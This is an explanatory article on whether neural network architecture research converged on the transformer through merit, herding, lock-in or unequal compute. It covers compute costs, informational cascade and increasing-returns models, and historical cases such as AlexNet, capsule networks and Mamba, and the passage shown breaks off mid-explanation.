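# Herding and unequal computing power in neural network architecture research

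## What an architecture is and how one comes to be adopted

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. The architecture is the design people choose before training begins. It specifies which operations the network performs, in what order, and how information passes between them. Two networks with different architectures can differ in what they learn, how fast they run and how much memory they need, even if they have the same number of parameters and the same training data. Researchers constantly propose new architectures. In *ArchSpace*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted 2,919 papers on language-model architecture from the three years to October 2026.

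Few of these designs are used. Nearly all large language models descend from the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. One explanation is that the transformer and its relatives are better, and that researchers learned this through argument and experiment. Another is that the field follows whoever can afford large experiments, and that a design that already has money, code and hardware behind it keeps its lead whether or not it is better. Judging between these explanations takes some knowledge of the designs and of what it costs to test one.

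### The main families

A convolutional network applies one small set of weights, a filter, at every position of its input. On an image, the filter might cover three by three pixels. Early filters typically respond to edges, and later layers combine their responses into larger shapes. Since the weights are the same everywhere, the network needs few of them and can detect a pattern wherever it lies. Convolution also works on text, which language models handle as tokens (words or pieces of words). *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1 (Allen-Zhu, 2025) adds small convolutions called "Canon layers" to language models. They give each token a weighted sum of its own values and those of the three tokens before it.

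A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. This state has to hold everything the network retains of earlier text. In simple recurrent networks, the training signal tends to fade or explode as it passes back through many steps, so they rarely learn links between distant words. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, eases this problem with gates, learned values between 0 and 1 that in the usual version control how much of the state to keep, overwrite and pass on. The steps still have to run in order, which suits graphics processors (GPUs) badly because they get their speed from doing thousands of multiplications at once.

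Transformers drop the step-by-step state. For each token *t*, an attention layer computes three vectors: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i, \qquad a_{ti} \propto \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})$$

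where *d* is the length of the key vectors. A second kind of layer then transforms each token separately. During training all the comparisons can run in parallel, which GPUs do well. The drawback is that their number grows with the square of the input's length.

Linear models avoid that growth by replacing attention with a memory of fixed size. In the simplest version the memory is a matrix *S*, to which each token adds one key–value pair and from which each query retrieves a result:

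$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

The cost per token stays constant, but the matrix can hold only a limited number of pairs before they blur into one another. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, compare two remedies. Mamba2 multiplies the old matrix by a factor between 0 and 1 at each step, so that everything in it fades at the same rate. DeltaNet looks up what the matrix already holds under the new key and overwrites part of it. Their own design, Gated DeltaNet, does both:

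$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

Here α sets how much the memory fades, and β sets how strongly new content overwrites old. The difference matters when a model has to retrieve a passkey from a long input. At 1.3 billion parameters, Mamba2's success rate fell from 99.2% on inputs of about 1,000 tokens to 30.4% at 8,000, while Gated DeltaNet's fell from 98.4% to 91.8%. Researchers have also arrived at this kind of memory in other ways. The survey *Speed Always Wins* (2025) sorts linear models into four groups by origin, though their formulas have gradually converged.

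A hybrid mixes full-attention layers with layers that need less compute, as Alibaba's Qwen3.5 does with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each full-attention layer. The full-attention layers provide exact retrieval, and the others limit the compute needed for long inputs. In the studies that *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) reviews, hybrids tend to outperform pure models of similar size, especially on long sequences.

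### How researchers compare designs

The most common measure is loss, a model's average prediction error. For a language model, it is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8%. A benchmark is a shared dataset with a scoring rule, such as a set of exam questions scored by the percentage answered correctly. A model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Allen-Zhu notes that Mamba-type models often reach a low loss early in training and then do poorly on complex reasoning.

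Every comparison also needs a baseline, the existing model that the new design is supposed to beat. Both models need suitable hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and the batch size (how much text the model processes between adjustments). Wang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model eleven times on the same data, changing only these two settings, and the final losses ranged from 2.488 to 2.512. This difference of about 1% matters because the same improvement would be hard to get in other ways.

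A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data and compute (the computing power used in training). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that when data is plentiful, a transformer's loss falls in proportion to $N^{-0.076}$, where *N* is the number of parameters. Doubling the size therefore cuts the loss by about 5%, and a 1% cut requires roughly 14% more parameters. So the difference in loss caused by a careless choice of learning rate for the baseline can easily be mistaken for an architectural advance.

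Chance can do the same. Training runs that differ only in their random starting point or the order of the data give different results, and this variation is called seed noise. According to Allen-Zhu, seed noise changes the benchmark accuracy of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens by 2–4%, as much as many of the gains that papers report.

He calls this size "academic scale", and its cost follows from a simple rule. Compute is usually counted in FLOP, single additions or multiplications. Kaplan and colleagues reason that each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes a prediction, hence 2*N* operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. Training on *D* tokens therefore needs

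$$C \approx 6ND$$

For an academic-scale run, that is 6 × (1.3 × 10⁹) × (10¹¹) = 7.8 × 10²⁰, or about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The rule leaves out the part of attention's computation that grows with input length. For a transformer of this size with inputs of 4,096 tokens, that part is about a sixth of the estimate.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars by assuming that a GPU costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and that training achieves 15–35% of its peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At the midpoint of each range, an academic-scale run takes about 880 GPU-hours and costs about $2,000.

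### From proposal to released model

An idea passes through four stages on its way to adoption: a proposal, a small test, a test at scale, and use in a released model. Writing a proposal takes little effort, but a new operation needs its own GPU code before anyone can train with it at a reasonable speed, and writing that code takes rare skills. DeltaNet, for example, appeared in 2021 with good results in language modelling, but according to Yang and colleagues it attracted little attention until 2024, when a new training algorithm made it efficient on GPUs.

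Most of the compute in the small test goes to tuning. *ArchSpace*, a public platform for such tests, first has contributors train models at five compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP to see whether the new design improves on the baseline's scaling law. A contributor who borrows the baseline's settings needs only five runs, but one who tries four to six model sizes at each budget, and sixteen combinations of learning rate and batch size for each size, needs at least 64 times the compute. The next step is to train a one-billion-parameter model on about 160 billion tokens. At that scale, the search for good settings took ten times as much compute as a single run.

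Most university groups drop out when an architecture has to be tested at scale. For Part 4.2 of his series, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models at Meta, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens each. He estimates that one run at the largest size costs roughly $100,000, and at that rate the whole set comes to about $3 million.

| Experiment | Compute (FLOP) | Approximate cost |
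|---|---|---|
| Five small runs with borrowed settings | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | $200–800 |
| The same five budgets, fully tuned | 0.9–1.4 × 10²² | $11,000–78,000 |
| One academic-scale run | 7.8 × 10²⁰ | $900–4,400 |
| One billion-parameter run on *ArchSpace*, borrowed settings | 1.5 × 10²¹ | $1,800–8,300 |
| The same with a search for settings | 1.6 × 10²² | $19,000–90,000 |
| One run with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²² | $100,000 |
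| Allen-Zhu's 64 runs | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | $3 million |

The few companies that train large models decide what to release, and this stage involves much larger sums. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent some $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training of the models it released. Much of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models. The public learns little about those experiments. Wang and colleagues complain that companies rarely report which architectural ideas failed, or why.

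Gated DeltaNet has gone from a research paper to a very large released model. Songlin Yang of MIT worked on it during an internship at the chip maker NVIDIA and later joined the large team behind *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which gave it a finer-grained gate. The team built a hybrid with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for any one token, and reported that it beat full attention on every task under an identical training recipe. According to Kimi (2026), the refined layer was then used in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters released in July 2026, nineteen months after the Gated DeltaNet paper. By then the design had merit in its favour, but it also had a connection to NVIDIA, fast code and a company willing to pay for the large test, so it is hard to tell from this case alone how much each contributed to its adoption.

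### Three claims about resources

People who say that money shapes architecture research may mean any of three things.

The mildest claim, the access claim, is that resources decide who can test ideas. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) warns that a researcher's institution, rather than the quality of an idea, may limit how far the idea gets. Yang and colleagues tested their models at 1.3 billion parameters in 2024. Nearly two years later, *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) tests another linear model at 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, although released models have grown much larger in the meantime. But unequal access need not distort the findings, just as particle physics is not considered unreliable because very few institutions can build an accelerator.

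According to the agenda claim, resources decide which ideas researchers try at all. DeltaNet's history fits this claim well, since evidence of its quality was already in print but researchers became interested only once the fast algorithm appeared. A narrow choice of topics is weaker evidence than it seems, because herding would narrow the field even if everyone had plenty of GPUs. Researchers herd when they take a direction because others took it, beyond what their own evidence supports.

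The outcome claim, that resources decide which ideas win regardless of merit, is much stronger. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes how this could happen, drawing on what Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery, in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software. A design that trains efficiently on GPUs attracts more benchmarks, better tools and more investment, until its prevalence looks like a theoretical necessity. The paper adds that this does not prove the alternatives superior.

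Whether an architecture won by merit or luck depends largely on what counts as merit. If merit means low loss for a given number of FLOP, a design that wins only because GPUs run it faster was lucky. If it means low loss per dollar on the chips people can buy, speed on a GPU is part of merit, and the luck was in how those chips developed. Comparisons in FLOP and in GPU-hours can therefore give different winners, and both can be correct.

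The claims lead to different expectations, and so does the view that insight led the way.

| Claim | What one would expect if it is true | What one would expect if insight led |
|---|---|---|
| Access: resources decide who can test ideas | Tests above academic scale come almost entirely from companies. Other groups stay at the size they can afford, whatever their question, and move up when they get more compute. | Access may still be unequal, but cheap tests predict the results of expensive ones, so a group with few GPUs can establish which design is better. |
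| Agenda: resources decide which ideas researchers try | Topics change when hardware, code or funding changes, without new results about quality. Groups with little compute mostly propose small changes to the dominant design. | Topics change after new results. Groups with different budgets and hardware arrive at similar designs independently. |
| Outcome: resources decide which ideas win regardless of merit | The winner's lead shrinks or disappears once rivals get equal tuning, data and compute. Designs that win fair tests remain unused. | The lead survives equal tuning by people with no stake in it, and holds as models grow. Theory or small tests pick the winner before the large investment. |

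One case fits two of these cells. Allen-Zhu devised Canon layers from experiments on artificial tasks with models below 100 million parameters. On ordinary text at academic scale, their benefit was generally smaller than the variation between random seeds. The runs at Meta used at least ten times as much text and better data. At every model size in those runs, the worst transformer with Canon layers had a higher average score on 13 benchmarks than the best one without them. The small experiments had picked the better design in advance, as one would expect if insight guided the research, but confirming it on ordinary text took a budget that hardly any university has.

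## Why researchers might converge on one design: the theoretical arguments

Economists and philosophers have built simple mathematical models in which a whole field can settle on the worse of two designs and stay there, even though everyone reasons well. In some of these models, people copy each other because they cannot see each other's evidence. In others, a design's early popularity makes it better, so later users are right to choose it.

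### Copying as a substitute for evidence

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) describe what happens when people choose one after another and see earlier choices but not the reasons for them. An informational cascade begins when a person's best option is to copy the people before her, whatever her own evidence suggests.

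Suppose a new architecture is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one, and research groups decide in turn whether to adopt it. Each group first runs a small private test that is right 70% of the time. A group whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. Suppose also that the new design is in fact better, though nobody knows this yet.

Ada's group goes first and follows its own test. Ben's group can work out Ada's result from her choice. If Ben's test agrees with hers, he does what she did. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin.

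| What Ada and Ben do | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both adopt | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 59.5% |
| Both reject | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 19.5% |
| One adopts, the other rejects | 21% |

If Ada's and Ben's groups have both adopted the design, Cleo's group adopts it too, even if its own test went badly. Two adoptions are about 3.1 times as likely when the design is better as when it is worse, while a bad test is only 2.3 times as likely when the design is worse. Cleo would therefore still see a 57% chance that the design is better. Dan's group, next in line, learns nothing from her choice, because she would have adopted the design whatever her test showed. Dan therefore faces the same decision and adopts it too, as does everyone after him. If Ada and Ben both reject the design, everyone after them rejects it. If they disagree, their choices cancel out and Cleo decides as if she were first.

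The crowd therefore ends up rejecting the better design with probability 19.5 / (19.5 + 59.5), or 24.7%. For tests that are right with probability *p*, the general formula is

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

A single group that relied on its own test would be wrong 30% of the time, so hundreds of groups watching each other do hardly better than one. If a hundred groups pooled their results and followed the majority, they would be wrong in fewer than 2 of every 100,000 cases. Groups in a cascade collectively have the same evidence, but only the first few results affect anyone's decision.

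The exact figure depends on small details of the model. In the version used in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), a group with balanced evidence follows its own test instead of tossing a coin. Choices then reveal more, and the error rate falls to 15.5%.

### How well the model fits architecture research

Parts of the model fit architecture research well. Companies rarely report failed designs, so outsiders often see a choice without the evidence for it. Small tests are noisy, and nobody has time to check everything. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) give scientific theories as one of their examples, because even physicists cannot examine the evidence for every major theory. They expect a theory's success to depend on the reputation of its early supporters.

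Unequal resources make matters worse in this model. If the best-informed person chooses first, everyone else copies, and the crowd is only as accurate as that person. If a company that can afford a large test chooses first, and its test is right 80% of the time, the whole field is wrong 20% of the time, however many universities run their own tests. The company would be more useful if it chose late, when its better evidence could overturn a mistaken cascade. According to the 2021 review, the judges of the ancient Sanhedrin voted from least to most senior, which similarly limited the senior judges' influence.

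The cascade model fits architecture research least well in assuming that people see only each other's choices, since researchers also publish results. Cascades are fragile because they rest on only a few groups' evidence, so one public result can be enough to make people consult their own tests again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for tests that are right 75% of the time. Without public results, a crowd of 1,000 ends up on the right option 81% of the time. This rises to 86% with an average of one public result per thousand decisions, and to 98% with ten. The calculation assumes that the public results are independent, but architecture papers often share benchmarks, training data and a badly tuned baseline, so ten papers can all repeat the same mistake.

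Public results also cover only the options that somebody has tried. The 2021 review gives an example in which everyone sees how well each choice turned out. Option A pays either 1 or −1, and option B pays either 2 or −2. Suppose A has been tried and pays 1. Someone whose private test indicates that B pays 2, and is right 70% of the time, expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 from B. She chooses A because it pays more than that. Everyone after her reasons the same way, so nobody ever tries B, although it may well pay twice as much as A. A researcher who has only one training run and a paper to finish faces much the same choice.

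Tests also cost money. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if each person has to pay for a test, however little, only the first one does so. The second person's test could at best cancel out the first, so she saves her money and copies the first person's choice. Taken literally, this is plainly false of machine learning, where people publish thousands of architecture papers because journals, conferences and employers reward novelty. It is more plausible for large-scale tests, because a university that spent $100,000 to confirm that the usual design is still the best would get little credit for it.

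### When popularity makes a design better

In a cascade, adoption changes what people believe about a design but not the design itself. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) studies technologies that improve as more people use them, a property economists call increasing returns to adoption. In architecture research, each new user of a design may write faster GPU code for it, find better training settings or train students who know how to fix it when it fails. The next user benefits from this work with little or no effort.

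The model has two kinds of user with different needs, who arrive in random order. Each user picks whichever technology offers more at that moment and keeps it. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and *n* is the number of groups that already use a design.

| | Payoff from design A | Payoff from design B |
|---|---|---|
| Groups whose work suits A | 10 + *n*<sub>A</sub> | 8.5 + *n*<sub>B</sub> |
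| Groups whose work suits B | 6.5 + *n*<sub>A</sub> | 12 + *n*<sub>B</sub> |

At equal levels of adoption, B is better than A by two points on average across the two kinds of group. At first each group picks the design that suits its work. But once B is two users ahead, even the groups whose work suits A do better with B, and once A is six users ahead, every group does better with A. From either point on, every new group picks the leader. Until then, each new group is equally likely to pick A or B, because the two kinds of group are equally common. The order in which groups arrive therefore determines which design wins, and the chance that A, the worse design on average, gets six ahead before B gets two ahead is 2 / (2 + 6), or 25%.

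Lock-in of this kind is much harder to undo than a cascade. A good public result for B might quickly break a cascade, but it would not break lock-in, because A really is the better choice for the next user. Nobody can see how good B would have become with the same number of users. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the work, therefore warns against explaining a technology's dominance by its superiority. Petrol cars beat steam cars, but they gained their lead in the late 1890s, when a few petrol designs were temporarily ahead.

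The model leaves out several things that make lock-in less likely. Returns may level off, and Arthur notes that two technologies can then share the market. Much of what people learn from training transformers, such as how to clean data or spread work over many GPUs, also helps with other designs. Nobody in the model can invest in a technology that is behind, but companies can and do. DeltaNet, for example, recovered after three years of neglect, which was a harmful delay but not permanent lock-in.

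### The hardware lottery and its software

Returns to adoption are probably strongest in chips and the software that runs on them. Sara Hooker's hardware lottery argument is partly that a new chip takes years to develop, so its maker optimises it for models that already have paying users. Today that means optimising it to multiply large matrices. Designs built from other operations run slower by comparison, and researchers may never train them at a size that would show how good they are. Hooker's main example is the neural network, whose basic methods existed for decades before suitable chips did.

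Hooker also helped measure one disadvantage of departing from common practice. *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when researchers move code from one kind of chip to another. The team chose more than 60 functions from each of three software libraries, including the 20 most used and a random sample from every level of popularity. They ran the libraries' own tests of these functions on a GPU and on a TPU, Google's chip for neural networks.

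| Library | Failed at least partly on the GPU | Failed at least partly on the TPU | Ran slower on the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

In PyTorch, 81% of the functions ran more than ten times slower on the TPU. A sorting function took about 6,000 times as long, while convolution, which is widely used, took only 1.5 times as long. This contrast is what we would expect from Hooker's argument, but in general, popular functions were not more likely to work on the TPU. 46% of PyTorch's 20 most used functions failed there, slightly more than in the whole sample.

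The measured slowdowns are probably larger than researchers would see in practice. The tests finish in moments, so fixed delays such as moving data onto the chip count for much more than they would in a long training run. The software also dates from 2022 and 2023. JAX, which its developers designed with TPUs in mind, moved between the chips with hardly any failures, so specialised chips don't have to lock researchers in if somebody pays for good software. The experiment is good evidence that unusual combinations of chip and library slow researchers down, and therefore that resources shape what people try. It did not test whether any superior architecture has lost out for this reason.

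### The case that convergence is learning

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, takes nearly the opposite view in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). He argues from seventy years of AI research that general methods which can use more and more computation eventually win by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers prefer to build in what they know about a problem. This is satisfying and helps at first, but the gains level off, and the extra complexity can make it harder to use more computation. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers spent years building in human knowledge, and then large-scale search or learning overtook their methods.

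Sutton's argument extends to the transformer, though he does not single it out. If some designs gain more than others from extra compute, and compute grows every year, the field ought to converge on the designs that gain most. On this view, researchers who give up on the rest are learning from experience, even if they seem to be following the crowd. A design's fit with the hardware is also a merit rather than luck, because a method that cannot use the available compute lacks the quality that matters most.

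Companies also have strong financial reasons to look for something better than the transformer. At OpenAI's estimated research spending in 2024, a design that did the same work with 10% less compute would have been worth up to $500 million a year to that company alone. Cascades require everyone to find copying cheaper than checking, but checking costs little compared with savings of that size. Public evidence has also been accumulating since 2017, and in the cascade model even occasional public results usually lead the crowd to the right answer.

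These are good reasons to doubt that the transformer is merely a fashion, but they don't explain as well why it beat its closest rivals. Recurrent networks, linear models and transformers are all general learning methods with no built-in rules of grammar. They differ partly in which kind of compute they use well, and LSTMs are poorly suited to the parallel compute that became cheap. To some extent, Sutton and Hooker describe the same events and differ over what counts as merit. Another architecture might have won if chipmakers had developed fast sequential processors instead, and that possibility is consistent with Sutton's argument.

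### Whether it helps to share one design

Even a design that won partly by luck may be worth sharing. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) discusses the hopes researchers had for the transformer as it spread from language to images, speech and protein structure. Computer vision specialists found that they could suddenly read papers on language and borrow techniques from them. If five fields use the same architecture, a faster attention algorithm written for one speeds up all five. If each field had its own architecture, someone would have to do the work five times, and probably nobody would do it for the smaller fields.

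Fishman and Hancox-Li accept this benefit but reject the comparison often made with unification in science. The kinetic theory of gases unified several laws by explaining why they hold. The transformer's success in many fields provides no such explanation, since researchers do not know why it works so well in any of them.

Their main objection is that each decision to improve the usual design makes the next such decision easier. A researcher who wants to develop a different kind of model lacks the software and the intuition that comes from years of practice, and cannot count on much interest from colleagues. The alternative then does badly, and people take this as a sign that it was a bad idea. They say the only way to know whether it was would be to invest "similar amounts of time and energy into those alternatives". They also point out that some of the transformer's success with images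 came from engineering improvements that work in convolutional networks too.

That last point weakens both sides' arguments. It means that people can credit an architecture with gains that came from something else, but also that improvements transfer between architectures. A field can therefore get some of the benefits of unification without using a single design, and researchers working on a neglected design do not have to start from nothing.

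Fishman and Hancox-Li also argue that diversity has value in itself. A scientist who gets the same answer from several different methods can trust it more, and a group of varied models often predicts better than a group of similar ones. They add that the alternatives have to work reasonably well.

### When diversity helps and what it costs

The philosopher Kevin Zollman has used models of scientific communities to study how long a field should keep several approaches going. His scientists choose between two methods with unknown success rates. In every round, each scientist uses the method that seems better, then sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with. Because the scientists share their results, this is closer to real research than the cascade model is.

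The community can still settle on the worse method. If the better method happens to give poor results early on, everyone who hears about them switches to the other one. Nobody then produces new evidence about the better method, so the mistake is permanent. Zollman found in 2007 that communities in which everyone sees all the results agree sooner, but more often on the wrong method. Where each scientist hears from only a few others, poor results spread slowly, and someone is usually still using the better method when its results improve. Zollman showed in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) that stubbornness can have the same effect, because scientists with strong initial opinions keep testing a method that others have dropped. But scientists who are both stubborn and poorly connected may take far too long to agree, so diversity is useful in these models only if it eventually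 ends.

Bikhchandani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for cascades. They recommend not telling some early decision-makers what others have chosen, and they note that people who are overconfident in their own evidence can benefit everyone else.

Suppose again that one test picks the better of two designs 70% of the time. If the whole field drops whichever design loses the first test, it drops the better one 30% of the time. If five groups run their own tests before anyone gives up, and the field then follows the majority, the error rate falls to 16%. With fifteen groups, it falls to 5%. Fifteen tests are cheap at academic scale. At 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, fifteen runs of the new design alone would cost about $1.5 million by Allen-Zhu's estimate, and most of that money would go to confirming earlier results.

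Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that poor communication helps a group of scientists mainly when the methods they are comparing are close in quality, the group is small and each round brings little data. In easier cases, sharing everything is best. Large architecture experiments look like one of the hard cases, since rival designs may differ by about 1% in loss and only a handful of companies can run the tests. Small experiments look like easier cases because thousands of people can repeat them.

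### What the models cannot settle

All of these models produce a field in which nearly everyone uses the same design, so the transformer's dominance cannot show which of them is right. They differ in what should happen when evidence for a rival appears. A cascade should break quickly. Under lock-in, the rival should stay unpopular until somebody pays for its software and tuning, and then catch up. If researchers have correctly learned which design is best, the rival should lose even with the same investment.

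The models also assume that one option is better for every purpose. But an architecture may be better at one size and worse at another, or better on a GPU and worse on a phone. The right outcome might then be several designs for different purposes, and the models give no way to work out how many.

Most of all, the conclusions depend on the models' assumed numbers, such as how often small tests pick the right design. If the tests are right 70% of the time, a cascade settles on the wrong design in a quarter of cases, but if they are right 90% of the time, it does so in only 6%. Finding out how often small tests of real architectures are right requires experiments.

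## How particular architectures won or lost

History provides less precise evidence than experiments, but it can show whether good designs have ever lost because they lacked suitable chips, code or money. Neural networks themselves are the best-known example of such a loss.

### Neural networks before and after GPUs

By 1989, researchers had most of the methods they needed to train deep networks, including backpropagation, which calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error. Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs had used it to train a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes. Yet most computer vision specialists ignored the approach for another twenty years.

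Training a neural network is mostly matrix multiplication, and the processors of the time could do only a few multiplications at once. Chipmakers had little reason to specialise while each new generation of general-purpose chips was much faster than the last. Some groups built chips for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s, but they found too few buyers. The usual AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited logical rules and were awkward for neural networks.

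GPUs were developed for video games and paid for by gamers, but they also happened to solve the hardware problem for neural networks. Researchers began to train networks on them in the 2000s. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later other researchers did comparable work with only a small number of GPUs.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built AlexNet, the network that convinced the field. They entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs and then had to sort new ones into 1,000 categories. AlexNet's top five guesses missed the right category for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Training took five to six days on two gaming cards, and the team split the network between them because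 it did not fit in one card's memory. The cards could have done at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations in that time, or 1/500 of an academic-scale run today. A university could therefore run the decisive test itself, on hardware that cost about $1,000.

The change would probably have come only slightly later without the Toronto group, because Dan Cireșan and his colleagues in Switzerland had already won image-recognition contests in 2011 with convolutional networks trained on GPUs. If gamers had not been buying GPUs, it might have taken many more years, since researchers alone were too small a market to pay for such chips.

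Besides GPUs, AlexNet relied on the ImageNet collection, which dates from 2009, and on newer techniques such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it memorises less. Someone with a modern GPU in 1995 would have had few labelled photographs to train on. Researchers who preferred other methods at that time had reasons other than fashion, because with the chips and data they had, those methods often worked as well with less computation.

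### Capsule networks

Hinton was not satisfied with convolutional networks even after they won. They can detect an eye, a nose and a mouth without accurately representing how these fit together, and they need many examples to learn what an object looks like from different angles. In 2017 he, Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst, all then at Google, published a version of the capsule network, an alternative he had been developing for years.

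A capsule is a group of units that outputs a vector instead of a single number. The vector's length indicates how likely it is that some part, such as an eye, is present, and its direction describes the part's position, size and tilt. Each capsule *i* multiplies its vector by a learned matrix to predict the vector of every larger object *j* it might belong to. The network then combines these predictions $\hat u_{j|i}$:

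$$s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat u_{j|i}, \qquad b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + \hat u_{j|i} \cdot v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is $s_j$ shrunk to a length below 1, and the weights $c_{ij}$ come from the scores $b_{ij}$, scaled so that each part's weights sum to 1. If an eye and a mouth predict the same face, their scores for that face rise, and they count for more in the next round. The network typically repeats this three times for each image.

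Capsule networks did very well on handwritten digits, with an error rate of 0.25%. On a standard set of small colour photographs, even an average of seven capsule models got 10.6% wrong, while the best convolutional networks got less than 4% wrong.

Paul Barham and Michael Isard, also at Google, thought that software was holding the idea back. Their paper *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019) discussed a later kind of capsule network that needed about a quarter of the arithmetic and a sixteenth of the parameters of a comparable convolutional network. But it ran much more slowly in both TensorFlow and PyTorch, and ran out of memory at much smaller sizes. These libraries get their speed from a limited set of hand-tuned routines. A capsule layer multiplies small matrices where an ordinary convolution multiplies single numbers. No routine did this, so the libraries had to copy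 and rearrange the data to fit the ones they had, which wasted time and memory. Compilers that generate new routines automatically either took too long or produced slow code.

Capsules are therefore a clear example of a design that needs few FLOP but many GPU-hours. They also needed someone with rare programming skills to spend weeks on an unproven idea, and to do it again whenever the idea changed. Money was not the obstacle, since Google had more compute than almost anyone.

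Slow software helps explain why nobody trained a very large capsule network, but it does not explain the poor results on small photographs, where researchers had enough computing power to run tests. In 2019, Inyoung Paik, Taeyeong Kwak and Injung Kim compared five ways of setting the weights between capsules and found that these methods often gave worse results than equal or random weights. So the central mechanism of capsule networks may not have worked well. With better software, researchers might have fixed it, or abandoned it sooner.

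### The transformer

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, the same year as the capsule paper. It also weights information by how well vectors match, a method called attention, but it does this with large matrix multiplications, which GPUs run efficiently. Translation systems had used attention as an addition to recurrent networks since 2014, and the transformer paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent part.

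Without the recurrent part, the network could train on all the tokens of a sentence at once, which kept the GPU busy. Attention also needed less arithmetic for translating sentences. Comparing every token with every other takes about *n*²*d* multiplications, where *n* is the number of tokens and *d* is the length of the vectors, while a recurrent layer takes about *nd*². For a sentence of 30 tokens and vectors of length 512, that is 0.46 million multiplications for attention and 7.9 million for the recurrent layer. Attention's quadratic growth with the number of tokens is now the transformer's main drawback, but it hardly mattered for sentences this short.

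The larger of the two models in "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs. It scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation using BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, and beat the best earlier systems by more than two points. OpenAI and Google then scaled up the paper's design, the Transformer. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 800 times as many as the 2017 model.

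Besides being faster, transformers made better use of distant context than LSTMs. When Kaplan and colleagues compared models of the same size, the two architectures did about equally well on tokens near the start of a text, but LSTMs fell behind on later ones. This is evidence that transformers were better models of text, although by 2020 far more people were working on improving transformers than LSTMs.

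Llion Jones, who co-wrote the paper and coined the name "transformer", remembers the project as informal. In an October 2025 talk reported by VentureBeat, he described ideas that came up over lunch or on an office whiteboard, and managers who did not press the team to choose a particular project or publish a certain number of papers. In January 2026, according to *Closing the Intelligence Gap* (2026), he called the transformer a feat of engineering rather than an architectural breakthrough. His account suggests that freedom mattered more than a corporate plan, but the team had that freedom at a rich company with a translation service, large datasets and plenty of GPUs. Jones now runs research at a company that recruits by offering similar freedom, which may affect what he remembers.

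Parallel training would have arrived without "Attention Is All You Need". A month before that paper, researchers at Facebook published a translation system built from convolutions, which also trained in parallel and beat Google's recurrent system. Transformers still prevailed over convolutions, so fitting the hardware was not enough to win. Nobody knows how well convolutional language models would have performed with the money that went into transformers.

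### How recurrence came back

An LSTM has to run in order because its gates depend on the previous hidden state. Mamba, which *The Transformer Isn't Dead* dates to late 2023, removes that dependence. Its developers, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, let the current input alone decide how much of the memory fades. Each number in the memory then follows a simple rule, $h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t$, and the GPU can compute every $a_t$ and $b_t$ in advance. Two steps merge into one of the same form:

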